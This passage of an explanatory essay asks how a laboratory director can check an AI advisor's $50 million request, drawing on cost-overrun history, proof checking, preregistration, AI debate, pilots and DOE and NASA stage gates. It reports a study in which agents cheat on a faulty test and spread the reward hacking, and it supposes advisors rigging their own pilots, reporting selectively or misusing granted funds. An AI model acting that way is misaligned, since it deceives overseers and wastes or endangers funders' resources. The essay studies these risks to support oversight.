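Optimism and strategy may both have affected the SSC. Its budget looks optimistic because it relied on factories automating many steps and rejecting only 0.5% of finished magnets, although only two of the first eight prototypes had been even partly successful. Leaving the detectors out looks more strategic, even if it was a departmental habit. But neither cause explains the $1.6 billion for stretching out the schedule, which was the funder's doing. According to Inside Science, congressional researchers who examined 30 large federal science projects linked many of the overruns to Congress providing less money than the projects needed to stay on track.

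Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013) that overruns can also arise when everyone is honest and realistic. Suppose 100 projects would each really cost $50 million, and estimators are equally likely to say $40 million or $60 million. Their estimates are right on average. But a funder that approves only projects estimated at $50 million or less will choose the 50 or so with low estimates, and every one of them will overrun by 25%. This weakens Flyvbjerg's case that systematic overruns must reflect bias or dishonesty, though the funder still has to pay for them.

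### Forecasting from finished projects

A funder can correct for overruns without knowing what causes them. The idea behind this method came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Kahneman gives an example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). His team in Israel was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. When he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done, the expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team took eight. The expert had also estimated about two years, because he didn't use what he knew about the other groups until Kahneman asked.

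Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of finished projects similar enough to the new one for their results to predict its result.
2. For each project in the class, divide the final cost by the estimate at approval, and put the ratios in order.
3. Decide what risk of an overrun is acceptable, find the ratio that matches it, and multiply the new estimate by that ratio.

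Suppose the director finds ten finished campaigns of simulation and measurement, whose ratios of actual to estimated cost were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.7. Eight of the ten cost no more than 1.6 times the estimate, so she should budget $80 million for the $50 million plan if she wants about an 80% chance of not exceeding it. The average ratio is 1.4, which makes the expected cost $70 million. If success is worth $60 million and is 90% likely, she can work out, without following any of the advisor's reasoning, that the plan has an expected loss of $16 million instead of the $4 million gain implied by the original estimate.

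Averages can hide extreme cases, which seem especially common in computing projects. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 information technology projects for *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average cost overrun was 27%, but for one project in six it averaged 200%. A group of ten finished projects might easily include none of these extreme cases.

Britain's transport department adopted a version of the method in 2004. Its original guidance for railways added 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. To show that such a rule works, its forecasts must also be closer to the final costs than other forecasts would have been. A fall in overruns alone would not be enough, because projects exceed any budget less often once it has been raised by half. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method's accuracy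 in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). On data from real projects, it predicted both cost and duration better than simulations of the project plan or projections from progress so far. Their projects were far smaller than the SSC, so this is only moderate evidence about very large ones.

Webre made a forecast of this kind for the SSC in 1988, which provides a rough test. The Energy Department had completed four accelerators in the 1980s. Two had stayed close to budget and two had overrun by 64% and 122%, for an average overrun of about 46%. Raising the department's SSC estimate by that average gave $6.4 billion in 1988 prices, or roughly $7.7 billion with inflation. The department did not publish a figure that high until 1991, but $7.7 billion was still far below the eventual $11 billion.

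A narrower reference class would have given a closer estimate. Webre noted that the two accelerators with large overruns used technology more similar to the SSC's than the two that stayed on budget. The two that overran did so by an average of 93%, which implies a cost of about $10.2 billion for the SSC. Webre also considered Isabelle similar, and it was never finished. Picking the right class is easy in hindsight, and Webre warned that even his full sample was too small for much confidence. Still, the choice of class matters a lot, since two reasonable choices gave estimates $2.5 billion apart.

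A good forecast is useful only if it influences the decision. Webre's figure was public in 1989 when the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction.

### Can an underestimate be useful?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought an accurate forecast could do harm. In *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), he described a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to use bamboo from nearby forests. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died, which happens once in several decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began looking for other plants to pulp, and the mill ended up with a more varied supply. If the planners had foreseen the trouble, they might never have built the mill.

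Hirschman's explanation was that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. If they saw the difficulties clearly but still undervalued their ingenuity, they would turn down many projects worth doing. Instead, they start because the estimate is misleadingly low, and once committed they find solutions. Webb fits this account fairly well. If NASA had asked for $10 billion at the beginning, Congress might have refused, and astronomers would have lost an excellent telescope.

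Flyvbjerg replied in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) that Hirschman had generalised from 11 development projects. If the principle held, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. Flyvbjerg checked 2,062 projects and found this in only about a fifth of them. A typical project cost more and delivered less than planned. He has also argued that understating costs leads funders to choose the wrong projects, since those that look best on paper are often the ones whose promoters understated costs the most.

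Critics including Lavagnon Ika objected that Flyvbjerg's test was too narrow for an idea about creativity and unexpected benefits. The objection has some force for basic research. A planner can forecast how many passengers a railway will carry, but nobody could have usefully forecast what LIGO's discoveries would be worth.

Even so, a funder that agrees with Hirschman does not need false budgets. If research often brings unforeseen benefits, the funder can raise its estimate of a project's value and keep its cost estimate realistic. It will then still approve some projects with uncertain benefits, without favouring whoever quotes the lowest price.

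### What is different about an AI's request?

Applying this history to AI advisors relies on argument, because there is no comparable record of large projects that AI systems proposed and costed. The most important difference is that nobody could do what Tyson did when he challenged LIGO's sensitivity, or what Panofsky did when he suggested a smaller collider. Reviewers could still compare foreign budgets, as Webre did, or make comparisons with earlier projects, as the Mars board did with earlier rovers.

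Reviewers also have less time to check an AI's request. Congress argued about the SSC for more than six years, and its analysts and auditors had months to prepare each report. An AI advisor can rewrite a $50 million plan overnight, and a large computing run can use up much of the money in weeks, so an audit like Rezendes's might arrive after the money was gone. But speed also makes it easier to build a track record. Webre had only four accelerators completed over a decade to draw on, while a laboratory might finish dozens of small AI-designed projects in a year.

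The number of plans the advisor compares also matters. It might estimate the costs of thousands of plans and submit the one with the most expected benefit for the least money. If ten plans are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the plan that looks cheapest will almost certainly be one with a low estimate. With thousands of plans and a wider range of errors, the winning estimate could be much too low, even if the advisor has no bias. The director should ask how many plans the advisor compared, and build her reference class from plans it selected the same way.

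Novel work may have no reference class. Nobody has finished a project that used the advisor's unfamiliar way of sorting materials, so past projects can't show how likely such a project is to succeed. They can still help estimate the cost, because most of the budget pays for familiar things such as simulation hours, alloy samples and instrument time. But costing each part separately leaves out the difficulty of making the parts work together. The Mars board gave the number of connected systems as one reason that mission was so difficult.

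The ratios from human projects may also be wrong for an AI, whose estimates could err by more or less than a person's. Current agents usually underestimate what they will need, so starting from the human overruns seems safer than assuming there will be none. From the first small grant, the laboratory should record each estimate at approval and the final cost, and use these records to begin replacing the human figures with the advisor's own. It should also record the projects it abandons, so that its reference class includes cases like Isabelle.

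## Which parts of a request can be checked?

Records of finished projects help a director judge a budget without examining the plan behind it. She may also be able to check parts of the plan, because an answer is often much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. The person checking doesn't need to trust whoever found the numbers or know how they did it.

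Multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, is a more useful example. Suppose a computer multiplies two grids A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and reports C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick test of the answer. The checker picks a random list of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the list. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance that a wrong answer passes with 20 separate random lists is less than one in a million. Checking with each list takes roughly n² steps, while the schoolbook method of multiplying A by B takes about n³. For grids with a million rows, the full calculation is about a million times as much work as one round of checking.

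### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, a program can check a whole argument. An author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and the program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found new results and then wrote the Lean certificates for its own arguments. This is a better safeguard than a human refereeing her own paper, because the program rejects any step that breaks the rules, whoever wrote it.

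People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, gives this caveat about its own collection of 68 problems in Lean. AI wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Epoch AI is looking for more experts to review them.

OpenAI's recent work on matrix multiplication shows how exact a reader has to be about which parts can be checked. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the power of n at which the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows under the best possible method. Volker Strassen lowered the best known upper bound from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, or 2.25. Several mathematicians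 have since proved this result independently, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other specialists. On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no method can do better.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes what the Lean proof covers. The formal theorem is that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. It applies to programs that only add, subtract and multiply, with each operation counted as one unit. The Lean proof leaves out two things in OpenAI's manuscript, which also allows division and shows that multiplying n-by-n grids takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size n. Leaving out division matters little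 for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change it over infinite fields.

*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that by 5 December an independent rebuild of the Lean proof had passed two separately written checking programs. The proof is about 258,000 lines long, has no missing steps, and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The bound for each size has not yet been formalized.

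People can rely on the theorem without understanding those lines. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that understanding the new solutions might take years, but that he assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. His assumption is hard to dispute for formalized proofs. For the others, he is relying on a track record that is good but not perfect. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error.

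A certificate also doesn't show how important a result is. On the way to 9/4, OpenAI's model proved that any circuit of simple logic gates needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates to test whether all the items in a list are different, where n is the length of the input. Researchers had wanted a bound of this kind since the 1970s. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a New Scientist report that OpenAI never flagged the result, and that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. Lean would have accepted this step regardless of its importance. The Computational Complexity blog post *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) predicted that proof checkers would give referees more time to decide which theorems merit publication. A funding panel could similarly use proof checkers to verify results and spend more of its own time judging their importance.

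But Lean checks a proof that already exists, and a resource request comes before the result. If an advisor asked for $50 million of compute to search for a proof, the laboratory could verify any proof the search found, but no checker could establish beforehand that the search would succeed.

### Why experiments have no such checker

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compare how quickly mistakes can be found in different fields. A proof assistant accepts an argument or reports the error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical simulation of a new material takes hours and gives only an indirect measure of its stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and then someone must interpret the measurements.

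Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, but by the time of publication other researchers had independently made only 736 of them, mainly because nobody could try most of the rest. Two materials scientists, Cheetham and Seshadri, assessed the proposed structures for novelty, feasibility and usefulness, and found that the overwhelming majority failed on at least one count.

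An advisor could still state part of its case formally. For example, it might prove that a certain alloy will survive 2,000°C if twelve assumptions hold. The proof checker Lean could then verify the reasoning, so the panel would only have to judge the assumptions. That would be real progress if they were familiar. But one of them would probably be that the simulation describes this alloy accurately, and most of the doubt would be about that assumption.

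### What a laboratory can check in advance

An advisor's claim of success is easier to test if the advisor has to state its prediction before anyone knows the result. Bisht and colleagues propose a public repository where AI scientists would have to register every hypothesis before running a simulation or an automated laboratory test. Clinical trials already require registration. Other scientists have mostly avoided it because it is extra work, but an agent could register its hypotheses automatically, so any failure to register would be deliberate.

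The proposal targets selective reporting. If an agent tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by luck. Those 50 may impress a panel that cannot see the other 950. Nobody has tried the scheme at scale, and Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get everyone to comply. A laboratory could start a registry for its own advisor without waiting for others to do the same.

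A correct prediction is stronger evidence when the result was surprising. Suppose the director gives the advisor's method a 20% chance of being sound, and a sound method would make correct predictions 90% of the time. If the method is unsound, the specialists' forecasts are the best guide to what will happen. If they give the predicted result a 10% chance and it happens, the probability that the method is sound rises from 20% to 69%. If they give it an 80% chance, the probability rises only to 22%. The specialists should therefore register forecasts too. The laboratory should also set the pass mark, because Kanke found that a model's success depended partly on the threshold it chose.

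A small trial of the requested calculation can test both whether the full calculation would work and whether it needs the amount requested. In the $50 million campaign, simulations cut ten thousand candidate materials to forty. The advisor could first run 100 of these simulations, chosen at random, and the laboratory's staff could repeat them with different software. If all 100 results agree, the staff can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the full set would disagree. But 3% of ten thousand is 300 candidates, and the campaign keeps only the forty that look best. Picking the best-looking results favours errors, just as picking the cheapest plans does, so the staff should check those forty especially carefully. Comparing the two programs would not reveal a mistake in physical theory that both share.

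Small runs can also lead to wrong estimates of computing time. The time for a standard quantum-mechanical simulation grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so a trial with a tenth of the atoms takes about a thousandth of the time. If the true power is 3.3 instead of 3, the full run will take twice as long as the staff would predict from the trial. The staff could estimate the power by timing trials of several sizes.

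The claim that a plan needs all the money requested is harder to test, because it means that no cheaper plan would work. Mathematicians call this kind of claim a lower bound. One example is enough to show that a cheaper plan exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every possible one. This is why Aaronson was more shocked that OpenAI could prove a lower bound on matrix multiplication than by the value 9/4 itself. According to Maier, the best earlier results had shown only that the task needs a constant multiple of n² steps. Nobody can prove a comparable bound for a search for a new material.

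A laboratory can instead describe the result it wants to other teams and AI systems, without showing them the advisor's plan, and ask for the fewest resources they would need to achieve it. One sound plan that needs less would refute the advisor's claim that its full request is necessary. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because a better method can go undiscovered for decades. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, remained the best known method for its task from the 1960s until October 2026, when OpenAI published one with slightly fewer arithmetic steps. OpenAI published an even better one in November.

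The advisor's argument may also cover less than it seems to. Before OpenAI's November proof, three mathematicians had shown that 9/4 was the best result that one particular kind of argument could give. Their finding applied only to that kind of argument, and other algorithms might still have done better. Similarly, an advisor that proves that its method costs $50 million has not shown that other methods cost as much.

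The people and AI systems searching for a cheaper plan should be as different as possible. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked them to propose further hypotheses. By one measure of variety, ten hypotheses about a materials paper amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas when they came from a single model and 3.6 when they came from ten different models. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Asking nine more AI systems for a cheaper plan may therefore add less than one new idea, so the laboratory should ask some people as well.

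The laboratory can also hide questions with known answers among the real ones. For example, it can add five alloys that it has measured but never published to the list of candidates. Random guessing would rank those five in the right order only once in 120 times. This tests the claim of success, and it is harder to game than a separate examination because an advisor that cannot identify the five cannot treat them differently from the other candidates. As with any track record, success on the five is weaker evidence about materials unlike them.

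None of these checks tests the claim about use.

### Can two AI systems argue it out?

If no person can find the mistakes in a plan, another AI system might. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge decide which one won. They hoped that defending a lie against a capable opponent would be harder than exposing one, so that training the models to win would also train them to be honest.

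The judge only has to follow the part of the argument on which the two sides disagree. Suppose one copy reports the result of a million-step simulation and the other says the result is wrong. The challenger asks for the result at the halfway point. If it accepts that result, the mistake must be in the second half; otherwise, there must be one in the first half. After 20 rounds of halving, only one step remains, which the judge can run herself.

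Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time could settle much harder questions through debate than by reading one side's proof. In a small experiment, a judge program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debating programs chose the pixels.

The halving method requires steps that a judge can check. A simulation has such steps, but an unfamiliar way of sorting materials may not break down into them. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a related problem in 2020, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the complaint doesn't help the judge tell which arguments are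 flawed.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges had not read. The judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate between two models, and 60% without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The director has no such text about an untested alloy.

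### Reviewing an advisor that is usually right

Many debate experiments compare debate with a single advisor whom the researchers assign to the wrong side half the time. Anyone who always believed that advisor would be right only half the time, so almost any form of review looks useful. Human review is harder to justify when the advisor has a good record, because it has to do better than simply accepting the advisor's recommendations.

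Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people against that standard. They gave each of 192 participants four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, then questioned an OpenAI model, then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants began by reading arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a debate with one turn each.

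People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answers. Reading both sides' arguments made no significant difference overall. It helped when the model was wrong, but the participants who read both sides gave slightly less accurate probabilities than the others.

The participants could partly tell good answers from bad ones. After talking to the model, they typically multiplied the odds they gave its original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so even wrong answers became more convincing. The model initially got 192 questions wrong, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of them. In 20 of those cases, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew contradictory statements out of the model or combined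 its replies to reach the answer. That supports looking for contradictions when a panel questions an advisor, though participants did not reach the right answer on most of the questions the model got wrong.

In a second study, participants used the internet to check a stronger model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They found that the people had probably contributed facts the model didn't know, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

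These were members of the public who spent about seven minutes on each question, and the models are now very old. A panel of specialists with two months and a laboratory would surely do better, but it would also face a far stronger advisor. The director can at least measure whether her panel helps, by comparing its verdicts with the advisor's on plans with known outcomes.

### When AI reviewers agree

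Approval from five AI reviewers may be little better evidence for a plan than approval from one, because, as Goldman argued, agreement among experts adds little when they are not independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train new models on the output of older ones. The models in Bisht and colleagues' experiment proposed similar hypotheses, which fits this explanation, but proposing similar ideas is different from missing the same flaw in someone else's idea. The shared mistakes in LabBench are more direct evidence.

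Suppose each reviewer approves 20% of unsound plans. If their errors are independent, a few reviewers together will catch nearly all unsound plans. But if half of each reviewer's errors come from flaws that no model recognises, 10% of unsound plans will get past all the reviewers, no matter how many there are.

| Number of AI reviewers | Unsound plans that all approve, independent errors | Unsound plans that all approve, half the errors shared |
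|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

In the shared case, even a hundred reviewers would approve 10% of unsound plans. A laboratory can estimate how much its reviewers' errors overlap by giving them all the same deliberately flawed plans and counting how often they all miss the same flaw. Their average scores would not show this overlap, since each reviewer has the same error rate in both columns.

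Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents built on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

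Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records went on to cheat. The cheats they saw were almost always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 of 80 cheated after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 of 80 cheated after two warnings. But most agents cheated despite a warning if the records already showed a cheat marked as accepted.

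Vaid's agents were copying work, so the results do not show that AI reviewers copy one another's verdicts. Vaid's reviewer was very good at its job, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A reviewer shown a file of approved requests might treat padded budgets as acceptable, but this is an extrapolation. Precautions would still take little effort. Each reviewer can judge the plan in a fresh session, without seeing earlier approvals or the other reviewers' opinions. Vaid found some support for using fresh sessions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents with no such history. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39%.

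### Is this the right next experiment?

Suppose the $50 million request passes every check: the advisor's registered predictions come true, its simulations cost what it said they would, and nobody finds a cheaper plan. The director still cannot check its judgment that the laboratory should measure these two materials next, rather than another pair from the forty or a cheaper sample at a lower temperature. The campaign will show her only the results of the experiment she chose, and to compare it properly with the alternatives, she would have to pay for those too.

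Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing a problem differs in kind from solving one, because it involves weighing scientific importance, feasibility, other people's needs and available resources. In their example of battery materials, a model can search for whatever property scientists specify, but the scientists have to decide whether conductivity or ease of manufacture is the bottleneck. People can judge some of these factors without following the advisor's reasoning. But the best choice also depends on what each experiment would reveal, and a superhuman advisor may know far more about that than people do.

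According to Faisal, Zamir concluded from the overlooked circuit result that people are still needed to decide which questions matter. The episode is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI's staff apparently missed the result too, and no one seems to have asked the model which parts of its proof were important.

If a laboratory funds only requests that it can check thoroughly, it will favour familiar materials and quick measurements, and may turn away the unfamiliar ideas for which it consulted a superhuman advisor. Bisht and colleagues warn more generally of the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6% as AI spread.

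The director can ask the advisor to list the cheaper experiments it rejected and record what it predicts each would have shown. Other teams will run some of them anyway. If their results keep matching the predictions, she will have some evidence that the advisor understands the alternatives, but probably too late for the $50 million decision.

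## How much should be granted, and in what stages?

The director has to decide whether to grant the $50 million before anyone can show whether the advisor chose the right experiment. She can still ask whether the request is a good bet. If it isn't, a small first payment may provide enough information to make it one.

### When is the full grant a good bet?

A funder who wants the best average result should grant a request when p × B > C, where p is the probability of success, B is the benefit of success and C is the cost. The break-even probability is C/B.

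Suppose the new material would be worth $400 million if the advisor is right, rather than the $60 million in earlier examples, and the campaign would produce nothing useful if the advisor is wrong. The break-even probability is 50/400 = 12.5%. The director can take her starting probability from a reference class of finished projects. If about one in ten similar campaigns succeeded, p is 10%, and granting everything loses $10 million on average (0.1 × 400 − 50).

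A national funder with hundreds of projects can rely on averages, because its gains and losses roughly balance out. A small laboratory that could not survive losing $50 million should demand better odds than 12.5%.

### What is a pilot worth?

On these numbers the director should refuse the full grant, but one time in ten she would give up a net gain of $350 million. A pilot could help her find those cases. Suppose a $3 million pilot succeeds 90% of the time when the advisor's claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false.

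Of 1,000 requests like this one, the claim would be true in 100, and 90 of those would pass the pilot. The claim would be false in the other 900, and 180 of those would pass. In total, 270 requests (27%) would pass, 90 of them with true claims. A pass therefore raises the probability that the advisor is right from 10% to 33%, well above break-even.

If the director pays for every pilot and gives the full $50 million to each request that passes, her average gain is

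0.09 × 400 − 0.27 × 50 − 3 = $19.5 million.

In economics, the value of information is how much a test improves a decision. Without a pilot, the director would refuse and gain nothing. With a free pilot, she would gain $22.5 million on average, so that is the most she should pay for this one. Even a perfect test would be worth only $35 million (0.1 × 350), so she should spend no more than that on checking this plan.

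The result depends heavily on the false-pass rate, f, which is 20% here. With the other numbers unchanged, the average gain in millions of dollars is 28.5 − 45f.

| False-pass rate | Chance the advisor is right after a pass | Average gain from pilot, then grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $28.5 million |
| 20% | 33% | $19.5 million |
| 40% | 20% | $10.5 million |
| 63% | 14% | about zero |
| 90% | 10% | −$12 million |

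The pilot pays for itself only while the false-pass rate is below about 63%. At 90%, false claims pass as often as true ones, so passing is no evidence that a claim is true. A director who knew this would skip the pilot and refuse the grant. But if she believed the rate was 20% when it was really 90%, she would expect to gain $19.5 million and would lose $12 million.

A pilot provides no evidence for an advisor's claim if the advisor can make it succeed whether or not the claim is true. The advisor might choose easy alloys for the pilot, or set a pass mark that almost any result would meet. Training that rewards approval could teach it to do this even without bad intentions.

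Retries have a similar effect. If a false claim has an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing within five. A director who pays for each attempt and makes the grant after the first pass loses about $4.7 million on average on such a claim. She should therefore design the pilot herself, set the pass mark in advance and count every failed attempt.

### Adding the risk of misuse

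The calculation so far assumes that the advisor will use the resources only for the stated plan. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5% chance that it will use the full grant for another purpose and cause a $10 billion loss. That adds an expected cost of $50 million to every full grant, as much as the grant itself. Since the director makes the grant only 27% of the time, the plan loses $13.5 million of its value:

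19.5 − 0.27 × 0.005 × 10,000 = $6 million.

The plan with the pilot loses money on average if the chance of misuse is above about 0.72%. Granting everything without a pilot would be much worse, losing an average of $60 million at a 0.5% chance of misuse.

This calculation assumes that the pilot reveals nothing about misuse and is too small to allow it, so an advisor that plans to misuse the grant is no more likely to pass than any other. That may be too optimistic. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the advisor is planning misuse, and that such an advisor always passes. The director would then make the grant in all of the dangerous cases instead of 27% of them, and the plan would lose about $31 million on average. A pilot that screens out bad science could therefore increase the share of dangerous requests among those that remain.

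Reducing the possible damage may be easier than estimating the chance of misuse. If the laboratory supplied compute that could run only the planned simulations, and this cut the worst loss to $1 billion, the plan would be worth about $18 million. The pilot would then break even at a 7% chance of misuse.

### How little anyone knows about these numbers

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a request like this, so the director should ask how far off each estimate would have to be to change her decision.

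With the other numbers fixed and no misuse, running the pilot first is the best policy across a wide range of starting probabilities, from 4% to 49%. Below that range she should refuse outright, and above it she should skip the pilot and grant the full amount.

| Starting probability | Grant everything | Pilot first | Pilot first, with 0.5% chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$42 million | −$6.5 million | −$17.2 million |
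| 5% | −$30 million | $3.3 million | −$8.5 million |
| 10% | −$10 million | $19.5 million | $6 million |
| 25% | $50 million | $68.3 million | $49.5 million |
| 50% | $150 million | $149.5 million | $122 million |

The benefit could also be much smaller than $400 million. Without misuse, the pilot is worthwhile as long as success brings more than about $183 million in benefits.

The laboratory can measure the false-pass rate by running the same kind of pilot on plans it already knows are unsound. If 4 out of 20 passed, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 44%, which is a wide range but entirely below 63%. The measurement would be misleading if the advisor could influence its own pilot in ways that whoever wrote the older plans could not.

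The chance of misuse is the hardest number to estimate, and it has the largest effect. A 0.05% chance reduces the plan's value by $1.4 million, while a 5% chance reduces it by $135 million. No existing method can reliably tell those two cases apart, so a director who reports a single expected value would give a false impression of precision.

Errors can also combine. If the campaign overran its budget by the average for the earlier reference class, it would cost $70 million. The plan would then be worth $14.1 million without misuse, but only $0.6 million with a 0.5% chance of it. That margin is too small to rely on, so the director should either reduce the possible damage from misuse or refuse.

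### The Energy Department's critical decisions

Funders of large projects have long released money in stages. At a stage gate, a project must meet set conditions before it gets more money. The current American rules for building laboratories and large instruments are in the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), an order approved in August. Projects normally pass through five "critical decisions", and each approval allows the department to commit more resources. Applied to the search for a new material, they might look like this:

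| Decision | What officials approve | A version for the AI's request |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need, without naming a solution | People agree that they need such a material |
| CD-1 | The chosen approach and a cost range | The advisor's campaign looks better than the alternatives |
| CD-2 | A fixed scope, cost and completion date | The pilot has passed and the budget is final |
| CD-3 | The start of construction | The laboratory releases the main funds |
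| CD-4 | Completion | Staff compare the results with what the advisor promised |

Separating CD-0 from the later decisions seems especially useful with an AI advisor. At CD-0, officials have to describe what they lack before anyone proposes a machine to provide it. A panel that did the same would judge the value of a result before reading a persuasive plan for getting it.

The order also warns that a project's owner has a conflict of interest and should never be the only person estimating its cost. The second estimator should come from outside the line manager's chain of command. For projects of $100 million or more, the department's project management office makes its own estimate before officials fix the budget, and another before construction begins. For an AI's request, a second copy of the advisor would not count as an outside estimator.

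The order would not automatically cover the director's case. It applies to capital assets that cost more than $50 million, so it would not cover a request for exactly $50 million even if computing time counted as a capital asset. An advisor that knew the rules could easily keep its request within that limit.

### NASA's 70% confidence level

NASA uses simulation to decide how large a budget to approve. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), a project team lists the remaining tasks, gives each a range of possible costs and durations, and adds known risks. A computer simulates the project thousands of times, drawing random values from these ranges each time. The joint confidence level is the share of simulations in which the project meets both a given budget and a given completion date. If 700 of 1,000 simulations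 meet both, the level is 70%.

NASA has required this analysis since 2009. It normally budgets for the 70% level but gives the project only enough money for the 50% level, and officials outside the project hold the difference. SpaceNews reports that in December 2023 NASA set February 2028 as the date for having a version of SpaceX's Starship ready to land on the Moon, at a joint confidence level of 70%, which still leaves a 30% chance of missing the date.

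The director could use a simpler version that covers only cost. In her reference class of ten campaigns, five cost no more than 1.2 times their estimates and seven cost no more than 1.4 times. She could therefore plan to spend up to $60 million on the campaign and hold another $10 million in reserve that only she can release.

Lin and colleagues found that agents' cost ranges often miss the true figure, so a simulation based on the advisor's own ranges would be less reliable. Ranges that are too narrow make a low budget look safe, and running more simulations does not correct this. Human teams can also misuse the method. The inspector general found that several NASA projects had chosen a confidence level to match their existing estimate instead of using the analysis to set the budget.

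### Have these gates improved results?

The inspector general's figures look encouraging. From 2000 to 2009, 85% of NASA's large projects exceeded their development budgets, and average cost growth was 53%. Of the first ten projects to launch after a joint confidence analysis, only five exceeded their budgets, two of them by more than 10%.

NASA had reset some of those budgets after earlier overruns. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, finished 3% over its revised budget of $1.72 billion and 83% over its 2006 budget of $969 million. The inspector general also noted that most of the ten projects were relatively small and simple.

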